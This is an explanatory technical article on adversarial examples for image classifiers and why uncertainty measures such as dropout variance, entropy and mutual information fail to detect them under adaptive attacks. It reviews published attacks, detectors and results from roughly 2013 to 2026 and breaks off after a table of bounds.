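# Adaptive attacks that defeat uncertainty-based detection of adversarial examples

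## What are adversarial examples, and how is a model's uncertainty measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The input is usually an image that the model labelled correctly until the attacker altered its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found such inputs for every network they studied.

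Some defences rely on a model being uncertain about adversarial examples. The defender measures the uncertainty and adds a detector, a rule that rejects suspicious inputs instead of letting the model classify them. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that the model gets wrong while remaining certain. How effective the defence is depends on whether such inputs exist and how much effort it takes to find them.

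Most of the basic definitions and attacks date from 2013 to 2018, and the experiments behind them used image classifiers that are tiny by 2026 standards. Those experiments are too dated to be good evidence about current systems, but the weakness persists and the vocabulary is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example in essentially the same way.

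### Logits and probabilities

A classifier network takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel intensities, and computes one number for each class. These numbers are the logits, written Z₁(x), Z₂(x) and so on, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

Fₖ(x) = exp(Zₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

The model's label is the class with the largest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88, and widening the gap to 4.6 raises it to 0.99.

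Three datasets appear repeatedly in this literature. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has larger images and 1,000 classes.

### Distortion and the perturbation budget

Networks tolerate random noise fairly well, so their sensitivity to deliberate changes is surprising. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels that run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet 51% still received the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

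*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the difference to the way many small changes add up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker raises the pixels with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε, every change increases the sum, by εmn in total, where m is the average size of a weight. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with weights of size 0.05 and a shift of 0.1 per pixel, the sum grows by 3.9. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the sum by about 0.14. This gap widens as the number of pixels grows.

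The size of the change is called its distortion, and its value depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, found by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank two changes in opposite orders. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Shifting each of them by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, gives an L-infinity distortion of 0.031 but an L2 distortion of 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distortion of 1 under both norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these norms matches human perception exactly. Researchers use them because they are easy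 to compute and compare.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest distortion the attacker may use. Some experiments fix a budget and count how often the attack succeeds within it. Others let the attacker use as much distortion as necessary and report the average distortion of the successful attacks. These two kinds of result are hard to compare. Papers also use different scales for ε, with some stating it on a scale of 0 to 255 and others on a scale of 0 to 1.

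Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must make it predict a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training a network means computing how its loss, a number that measures error, varies with the weights, and then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute how the loss varies with the pixels, and adjust the pixels to increase the loss. For classifiers, the loss L(x, y) is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y for input x.

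The cheapest version takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The attack changes every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. The softmax probability alone was therefore a poor way to detect the attack.

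A single large step assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way, which it does not. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient each time. This is the basic iterative method, or BIM:

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₙ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. They moved each pixel by 1 on the scale of 0 to 255 at each step and took about ten steps when ε was 8. In their test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest ε, but larger values barely lowered it further until ε passed 32. The iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM when ε was below 48, with much finer changes to the picture.

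Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is nearly the same procedure with a random starting point inside the budget, often repeated from several starts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. To test whether the search gets stuck in poor solutions, they ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of five images per dataset. The runs ended in different places but at very similar values of the loss, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

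The same paper used PGD for defence through adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 8, its accuracy depended on the attack, falling to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack starts from a different question, namely what the smallest change is that produces a chosen wrong label t. In its L2 form, the attacker uses gradient descent to minimise

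‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max(Zₛ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

where s is the likeliest class other than t. The first term keeps the distortion low. The second falls as the logit of the target class overtakes its nearest rival. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the attacker finds a good value by repeated trial.

Much of the attack's effectiveness comes from using logits in ℓ. Near the original image, the probability of the target class is close to zero and almost flat, so its gradient is tiny. For a loss built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ there, against 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large later on, when the distortion term has almost no effect. Logits change almost linearly between the two points, so one value of c works for the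 whole search. With this attack, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks protected by defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

The parameter κ (kappa) sets how confidently the model must misclassify the example. At κ = 0, the attack stops rewarding further increases in the target class's logit once it equals the highest other logit, so the example barely crosses the decision boundary. A larger κ requires the target logit to exceed every other logit by at least κ, which makes the target class at least exp(κ) times as probable as any other. With two classes, κ = 5 gives the wrong answer a probability above 0.99. Increasing κ also increases the distortion.

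FGSM is clearly the weakest of these attacks, but it is less clear which is the strongest. When Mądry and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner loss in their own procedure to attack the same CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 46.8%, a slightly smaller drop than twenty steps of ordinary PGD had caused.

### Getting many networks instead of one

A model can be uncertain about an input even when it assigns a high softmax probability. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, illustrate this with a two-class problem in which a point far from all the training data receives a probability of 1. The data don't support that number, because the fitted function keeps rising beyond the region where training examples constrain it, and other functions that fit the data equally well would take different values there.

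A Bayesian neural network takes those other functions into account. It has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The designer chooses a prior distribution, and the training data turn it into a posterior, which favours settings that explain the data well. To make a prediction, one draws many settings from the posterior, runs the network with each and averages the class probabilities. Each draw gives one network, called a sampled network here. The sampled networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, but they can differ elsewhere.

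Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method whose draws approach the true posterior in the long run, comes closest. According to *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters. Variational inference takes less computation. It searches a simple family of distributions for the member nearest to the posterior, but even the nearest member may not be very close.

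Monte Carlo dropout needs the least computation of these approximations, and most detectors have used it. Dropout was introduced to prevent overfitting by setting randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, and engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network many times and treated the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. They argued mathematically that this approximates Bayesian inference, with each random dropout pattern giving one sampled network.

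They tested it without an attacker, on an MNIST image of the digit 1 that they rotated through twelve positions, with 100 passes at each. The predicted label was 1 for the first five positions, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. Around the switch to 5, the outputs of individual passes ranged over almost the whole interval from 0 to 1, which showed that the model was uncertain about the label 5.

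An ensemble gets varied predictions from several networks trained separately on the same data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained five networks by default, using different random starting weights and a different random data order for each, and averaged their probabilities. They offered this as an alternative to Bayesian methods, and the members of an ensemble are not literally draws from a posterior. This distinction rarely matters for measuring uncertainty. For example, *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) applies the same formulas to dropout passes and ensemble members.

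### Three measures of uncertainty

Suppose there are M sampled networks. Network m gives class k the probability pₘ(k), and the average over all M networks is p̄(k). Predictive entropy is the entropy of that average:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄(k) log p̄(k)

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty, whatever its source. It is zero when the averaged prediction puts all the probability on one class, and largest when the probability is spread evenly across classes. With natural logarithms, the maximum is log 2 = 0.693 nats for two classes and log 10 = 2.303 nats for ten.

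There are two sources to separate. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data: a model of fair coin flips should answer 0.5, and more training will not improve on that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could remove it. Mutual information aims at the epistemic part by subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

If every network gives the same probabilities, the two terms are equal and nothing remains. Mutual information is thus a measure of disagreement.

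Dropout variance measures disagreement more directly. It takes the variance of each class probability across the sampled networks and sums over the classes:

V = Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ(k) − p̄(k))²

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, average the variance over the classes instead of summing it, so their values are the summed ones divided by the number of classes. They also show why variance and mutual information tend to rise and fall together. Replacing log p with its first-order approximation, p − 1, in the formula for mutual information gives exactly the summed variance.

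Two classes and two sampled networks are enough to show how the measures differ.

| Probability of class 1 in the two networks | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is the same in the first two cases, because the average is 0.5 in both. If both networks output 0.5, they agree that the input is ambiguous, as a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 might be. Networks that output 1 and 0 disagree, each with full confidence, which is the pattern one would hope to find on an adversarial example.

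An attacker wants the case where both networks give class 1 a probability of 0.99. All three measures are then low, whether or not class 1 is the right answer, because none of the formulas contains the true label. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because the term it subtracts is never negative. An attacker who pushes the averaged prediction close to certainty therefore lowers both. But mutual information can be low even when entropy is high. Two networks that both give the wrong class 0.51 would pass a detector based on mutual information or variance, though not one based on entropy.

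The split into two kinds of uncertainty is still standard in 2026, and the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) presents it with the same formula for ensembles. However, the measures have drawn objections that apply even without an attacker. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the objection that mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance. With two classes, for example, mutual information is only 0.193 when sampled networks spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, but 0.693 when two networks assign probability 1 to different classes. That paper instead uses a variance computed separately for each label. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* repeats a concern from earlier work that measured epistemic uncertainty can shrink as models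 get larger, even when the gaps in the training data remain.

### From a measure to a detector

A defender can turn any of these quantities into a detector by picking a threshold τ and rejecting every input whose uncertainty exceeds it. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed an early detector of this kind that uses dropout variance. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt it for MNIST with 30 passes per image and τ = 0.02. Their version rejected 96% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and another early attack, and its false positive rate, the share of normal inputs that it wrongly rejected, was below 1%.

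Evaluating a detector requires both its detection rate and its false positive rate, since a detector that rejects every input catches every attack. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector with a 96% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate raises about 110 alarms, and roughly 100 of them are false.

Lowering τ catches more attacks but also rejects more normal inputs. The ROC curve plots this trade-off for all thresholds, and the area under it, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a random adversarial input has a higher uncertainty than a random normal one. Suppose three normal images have uncertainties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and three adversarial ones have 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30. The adversarial image has the higher uncertainty in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5.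 Below 0.5, adversarial inputs tend to have lower uncertainty than normal ones, so a defender who rejects uncertain inputs will tend to reject normal images more often than adversarial ones.

Some studies instead report average selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the inputs that the detector keeps, averaged over all rejection rates. If uncertainty is informative, accuracy on the remaining inputs should rise as the detector rejects more inputs.

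### What the attacker knows

These scores mean little without a statement of what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about both the classifier and the detector, including their parameters.

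The limited-knowledge attacker relies on transfer. Adversarial examples made for one network often work on another, even when the two were trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues observed this on MNIST, where examples made for one model caused error rates ranging from 2% to 87% on the others. The attacker can therefore train a substitute for the defended system, create adversarial examples for it, and try them on the real system.

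Even an attacker with perfect knowledge of a model cannot predict which units Monte Carlo dropout will drop on the next random pass. The standard solution, described by Feng and colleagues, is to average the model's prediction over this randomness and attack the loss of that average.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner test three levels of attacker knowledge in order. They begin with a strong zero-knowledge attack, because a detector that misses it will also miss attackers who know more. They then try an adaptive attack with perfect knowledge. The limited-knowledge test is informative only if the first attack fails and the second succeeds, because only then is it unclear whether the attacker needs the detector's parameters or can use a substitute.

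## Why was uncertainty expected to reveal adversarial examples?

A threshold on uncertainty can catch attacks only if the model is more uncertain about adversarial examples than about normal inputs, and the formulas don't guarantee this. In 2017, several research groups argued that it should be, because adversarial examples lie away from the training data, where a Bayesian model's uncertainty should be higher. The networks and attacks in their experiments are long out of date, but *GeoDetect* (2026) still relies on this argument to detect attacks on vision-language models, which relate images to text.

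### The off-manifold argument

Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. Researchers often picture them as lying on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Changes such as rotating an object or adjusting the light move along this surface from one plausible image to another, while moving off it produces an image that no camera would record.

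The argument then runs as follows:

1. Natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold.
2. An adversarial change pushes an image off that manifold.
3. A Bayesian model is uncertain about inputs far from its training data.
4. Uncertainty should therefore be higher on adversarial examples than on normal images.

Measurements support the claim about natural images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated the dimension of each CIFAR-10 class with two statistical methods, which gave about 10 and about 20, although each image has 3,072 colour values. ImageNet classes had roughly 20 dimensions out of 150,528.

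Feinman and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming adversarial changes move an image off the manifold. Their intuition came from earlier work in which carefully moving an image along the manifold changed what it really showed. Since an adversarial change preserves the true class, they supposed that it must move the image off the manifold. This doesn't strictly follow, because some movements along the manifold also preserve the class. For example, a photograph of a cat from a slightly different angle is still on the manifold and still shows a cat.

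Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, gave a better reason, which is that an attacker can usually change every pixel and so uses all the dimensions of the image space. Suppose the manifold has 20 dimensions near some CIFAR-10 image. A change in a random direction then has, on average, only 20/3,072 of its squared length along the manifold, or 0.65%. Attackers don't choose random directions, but they would have to choose very unusual ones to stay on the manifold by accident. *GeoDetect* offers some recent evidence from a version of the vision-language model CLIP. In the model's internal representations, adversarial images had more of their squared length in directions where normal images have very little.

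This argument has two difficulties. Random noise also moves an image off the manifold, so by this argument, uncertainty should also rise for a harmless grainy photograph. Adversarial examples also may not lie far from the manifold. Ma and colleagues, summarising earlier work, described them as off the manifold but close to it, and Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, acknowledged that attacks which minimise the distortion keep the image near the data.

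How quickly uncertainty rises with distance therefore matters a great deal. The clearest case is the Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places a probability distribution directly on functions. It starts with a wide range of functions, gives weight to those that fit the training data, and takes the variance of their predictions at a new input as its uncertainty. A kernel function determines how strongly the values at two inputs depend on each other. With the common RBF kernel, this dependence is

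k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where the length scale ℓ sets how fast it fades. If there is a single noise-free training point at distance d and the variance before training is 1, the variance at the new input is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²). This is 0.98 at a distance of 2ℓ and 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, but only 0.01 at a distance of ℓ/10. So for this model it is a mathematical fact that uncertainty grows away from the data. It is equally a fact that a small enough step hardly changes it.

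Researchers hoped that neural networks with dropout would behave the same way, because Gal and Ghahramani had shown that dropout training approximates inference in a deep Gaussian process. They illustrated this with about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the last training point, a network with dropout switched off predicted an absurd value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was no better, but the model was uncertain about it. The amount of uncertainty varied with the design of the network, and for one with a different activation function, they had to enlarge the uncertainty band in the plot to make it visible. The example also had only one input variable, time, whereas an image can move away from the training data in thousands of directions.

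Ordinary networks don't become uncertain in every direction away from the training data. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until a standard network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. The resulting images spread over about 3,060 of the input space's 3,072 dimensions. The experiment used the softmax probability of single networks, which Bayesian methods are meant to improve on by averaging over sampled networks, and it shows how much that averaging has to correct.

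The conclusion also requires uncertainty to be high everywhere off the manifold that an attacker can reach, a condition the four steps leave out. Even if uncertainty is higher there on average, it may be low in some places, and the attacker can search for them. Later theoretical work reached a version of the conclusion for idealised Bayesian models, but in 2017 the evidence for real networks was experimental.

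### Dropout variance combined with density

Feinman and colleagues distinguished three places where an adversarial example might lie relative to the training images of the class that the model wrongly predicts. It might be far from all those images, close to them and to the decision boundary, or close to them in a pocket far from the boundary. They expected the last case to be the hardest to detect.

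They used one measurement for distance and another for uncertainty. For distance, they took the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, written φ(x), on the theory that the manifold is simpler there than in pixel space. They then estimated how densely the training images of the predicted class t surround the input:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the training images xᵢ of class t, and the bandwidth σ sets how near an image must be to count. A low density suggests that the input doesn't resemble the class the model assigned to it. As the basic iterative method altered a few MNIST digits, the density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the label changed.

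The detector measured uncertainty as the variance across 50 dropout passes. Uncertainty can add information because two inputs may be equally far from their nearest training points but differ in uncertainty, depending on where the rest of the data lies. A logistic regression made the final decision by weighting the two measurements and converting the total into a probability.

They tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cut from street photographs. The classifiers were small convolutional networks with a dropout rate of 0.5, and they labelled 98.7%, 82.6% and 92.2% of normal test images correctly. The attacks were:

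- FGSM, the single-step attack.
- BIM-A, which is the basic iterative method stopped as soon as the label changes.
- BIM-B, which is the same method run for a fixed number of steps, well past that point.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which repeatedly picks the two pixels that do most to promote a chosen wrong class and changes them.
- The L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which tries to change few pixels.

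Each attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy to between 0% and about 7%. Feinman and colleagues then made a noisy copy of each image, with a random change the same size as the adversarial one, and counted these copies as normal inputs that the detector should accept. This was a sensible control because noise also moves images off the manifold.

For most attacks, uncertainty did rise. On MNIST, it was higher than for the original image in 92% of cases under FGSM and in about 99% under BIM-A, JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, the figures ran from 75% for FGSM to 94% for JSMA. BIM-B was the exception, and on CIFAR-10 it usually lowered uncertainty. The ROC-AUC of the combined detector was as follows, with BIM-B included in the last column:

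| Dataset | FGSM | BIM-A | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.855 |
| SVHN | 0.890 | 0.821 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.902 |

These scores are good, but Feinman and colleagues trained the logistic regression on adversarial examples from the same attacks they used to test it, an advantage a real defender would lack. In the same paper, they criticised an earlier detector for learning from generated attacks, since nobody knows how well such a sample represents future attacks. Their own method is less exposed to this problem because a regression with two inputs can memorise very little. But how it weighs density against uncertainty still depends on the attacks it was trained on, so the scores measure performance only on known attacks.

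The results also support the off-manifold argument less than they seem to. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was higher on the adversarial image than on its noisy copy in 68% to 88% of cases, excluding BIM-B. But for FGSM and BIM-A, the adversarial perturbation and the noise had the same average L2 size. Random noise is directed almost entirely off the manifold, so the noisy copies should have been at least about as far from it as the adversarial images, and something other than distance must have raised the uncertainty.

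On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distortion was 2.74 for FGSM and 0.48 for BIM-A, yet BIM-A raised uncertainty more often, in 83% of cases against 75%. BIM-A stops just after the label changes, which leaves the image beside the decision boundary. Sampled networks put the boundary in slightly different places, so they would probably disagree there whether or not the image is on the manifold. If this explains the result, the detector was largely recognising attacks that had stopped early.

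### Entropy and disagreement in other Bayesian networks

Li and Gal came to adversarial examples while trying to correct a known fault of variational inference, which tends to underestimate uncertainty. Variational inference penalises an approximation for covering weight settings that the true posterior rules out, but not for missing settings that the posterior allows. They trained dropout networks with a family of alternative objectives indexed by a number α, where α = 0 is ordinary variational inference and larger values encourage broader coverage. They used adversarial images to test whether the resulting uncertainty behaved sensibly far from the data.

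The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and classified MNIST digits. Uncertainty was measured as predictive entropy over ten dropout passes. Under a single-step attack, an ordinary network confidently gave wrong labels to images that a person could still read. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but their entropy was high and kept rising with the step size.

Li and Gal then attacked images of every digit except zero with an iterative method that increased the predicted probability of zero, moving each pixel by 0.01 per step. After 40 steps, the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain. By the time they became confident that an image was a zero, it looked like one. This is the most encouraging result of the period because it suggests that an attacker can make the model certain only by changing what the picture shows. However, the evidence consists of curves and example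 images for one target digit, with no detection rate or false positive rate. Li and Gal called the results initial and wrote that adversarial inputs needed much more research.

*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) tested whether the effect depended on dropout. It compared four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, including one with Monte Carlo dropout, and recorded predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio. The variation ratio is the share of sampled networks that do not predict the most common label. If 70 out of 100 networks predict 7, it is 0.3.

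Rawat and colleagues used FGSM to attack the average prediction of 100 sampled networks. As the attack strength ε grew, accuracy fell quickly and all three uncertainty measures rose. Uncertainty also rose with attack strength when the adversarial examples came from a separately trained ordinary network. They concluded that such measures could be the basis of a detector, but they did not build one or report detection rates.

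Two of their other observations count against the plan. Random Gaussian noise produced much the same pattern of uncertainty as FGSM at a comparable strength. They reasonably saw this as confirmation that the networks treat adversarial images as far from the data, but it also means that a detector might reject noisy images that the model would have labelled correctly. They also tried images of pure noise, for which any label is meaningless. One type of network, trained with probabilistic backpropagation, was highly confident on two of the three kinds of noise, and the other networks also behaved unpredictably. Because these images resemble no digit, they are about as far from the training data as an MNIST classifier's inputs are likely to be, so the claim that Bayesian networks are uncertain far from their training data failed in a fairly simple case.

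### Gaussian processes

If the trouble lies in the approximations, a real Gaussian process should do better. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, tested this on four binary classification tasks: telling 3 from 8 and 1 from 9 in MNIST, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting spam. Their detector used the mean and variance that the Gaussian process computes before converting its output into a probability. It rejected any input whose values fell outside the interval containing 95% of the values for normal inputs.

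The results varied widely with the attack strength, ε. On spam, the detector rejected between 89% and 100% of inputs altered by FGSM-style attacks with ε = 0.2. It also rejected 8% of normal emails. With ε = 0.001, it rejected only about 4% of the altered emails, a lower rate than for normal emails. On 1 versus 9, it rejected few images at ε = 0.1 but most or all at ε = 0.4 for nearly every source of attack. The malware results are weak evidence about detection, because most of the altered files still received the correct label and so were not adversarial examples.

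The detector did worst against the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Grosse and colleagues created adversarial examples on two or three neural networks for each task and transferred them to the Gaussian process. On the 3-versus-8 task, the examples reduced the Gaussian process's accuracy from 94% to about 54%, and the detector rejected none of them. On spam and 1 versus 9, it rejected at most 0.2%. The attacker in this test knew nothing about the detector and had no access to the Gaussian process.

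Grosse and colleagues suggested that the kernel might be responsible for the failure. The RBF kernel measures distance with the L2 norm, which this attack minimises, so the altered inputs stay too close to the data for the variance to rise much. They left whether another kernel would help to future work. The explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the failure occurred in the model where uncertainty is most reliably linked to distance.

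### Lowering the uncertainty of normal images

A detector can also improve if the network becomes more certain about normal images, because the detector can then use a stricter threshold. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, did this by replacing uniform dropout with a version that adapts to each image. They kept the off-manifold premise and also assumed that the adjustment would reduce uncertainty more for normal images than for adversarial ones. They had no proof of the second assumption and relied on experiments.

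In their scheme, the network keeps unit i with probability πᵢ and multiplies its output xᵢ by 1/πᵢ when it does, so that the average stays the same. The unit then adds a variance of

xᵢ² (1/πᵢ − 1)

to the layer's output, before the next weights act on it. A unit with an output of 3 adds 9 if the network keeps it half the time, but only 1 if it keeps it nine times out of ten. The method therefore assigns high probabilities to strongly active units and low ones to the rest, while a limit on the number of random draws preserves some randomness. The detector runs the image through 20 such sampled networks and rejects it if their mutual information is too high.

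Sheikholeslami and colleagues used larger networks than the earlier studies and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cats and dogs. Besides FGSM, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, they used the momentum iterative method, a form of BIM in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier ones. They scored the detector only on images that the attack had turned from correct to incorrect. The CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, together with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which had no fixed budget, were:

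| Attack | Accuracy under attack | ROC-AUC, uniform dropout | ROC-AUC, minimum uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.9% | 0.770 | 0.819 |
| Momentum iterative method | 5.4% | 0.696 | 0.744 |
| BIM | 5.2% | 0.696 | 0.670 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 11.7% | 0.788 | 0.816 |

The new method improved on uniform dropout in three of the four rows and did worse against BIM. Both detectors did clearly better against FGSM, which left most images correctly classified, than against the two iterative attacks that fooled the classifier almost every time. These scores are somewhat generous because Sheikholeslami and colleagues chose the detector's settings separately for each attack. With one group of settings for all the attacks together, the new method's ROC-AUC was 0.760 on CIFAR-10 and 0.704 on cats and dogs, compared with 0.717 and 0.661 for uniform dropout.

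### What the attacks were trying to do

Nearly all of these experiments used attacks that aimed only to produce a wrong label. Feinman and colleagues ran standard attacks against the classifier alone. Rawat and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the Bayesian network, but used that access only to raise the classification loss. Grosse and colleagues designed attacks for Gaussian processes that followed the gradient of the mean and ignored the variance, because with two classes only a change in the mean can flip the label. They noted that attackers who adapt to the detector would need further research. As defined in the previous section, these were zero-knowledge attacks on the detector, however much the attacker knew about the classifier.

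Li and Gal's iterative attack is a partial exception. It raises the probability of one class towards 1, which also lowers predictive entropy, the detector's measure, even though the attack was not designed to defeat a detector. The result is therefore more informative than the single-step tests, but it covers only one target digit and one simple attack.

Only Sheikholeslami and colleagues tested an attack that deliberately pursued both goals. Their attacker tried to minimise

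μV(x′) − L(x′, y)

where V is the dropout variance, L is the classification loss and μ sets how much the attacker cares about the detector. They averaged the gradient over 50 random draws and tried μ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the cats-and-dogs images. Adding the variance term made the attack succeed less often against every version of the detector. The ROC-AUC fell slightly for the minimum-uncertainty detector and rose slightly for uniform dropout. On these figures, an attacker gains very little from knowing about the defence.

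But the adaptive attack took only one step. It was built on FGSM, which usually failed even when fooling the classifier was the only goal. Ordinary FGSM with a budget of 10 left the cats-and-dogs classifier with an accuracy of 75%, whereas the momentum iterative method reduced it to 13%. With a single step, the attacker also can't change the label first and then look for a region where the sampled networks agree. Two years earlier, Carlini and Wagner had defeated the original dropout detector with an attack that took many steps.

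## Why can a wrong answer come with low uncertainty?

Dropout variance, predictive entropy and mutual information are all low when the sampled networks agree confidently, even if they agree on a wrong class. A little algebra shows how low, and the result applies to any classifier, including modern ones. But the algebra doesn't show whether an attacker can produce such agreement with a small change to the input. The evidence on that below comes mostly from small networks of 2017 and 2018, and much of it appeared in papers that argued for uncertainty as a defence.

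### How agreement limits each measure

Suppose the sampled networks give a wrong class t an average probability of 1 − d. Expanding the square in the definition of dropout variance gives

V = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k)² − Σₖ p̄(k)²

The squared probabilities of a single network add up to at most 1, so the first term is at most 1. The second term includes the square of p̄(t), so it is at least (1 − d)². Therefore

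V ≤ 1 − (1 − d)²

Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so a limit on the entropy covers both. The entropy is largest when the remaining probability d is divided evenly among the other K − 1 classes, which gives

I ≤ H(p̄) ≤ −(1 − d) log(1 − d) − d log(d / (K − 1))

For ten classes, the limits are:

| Average probability of the wrong class | Dropout variance at most | Entropy and mutual information at most (nats) |
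|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.545 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.078 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.010 |

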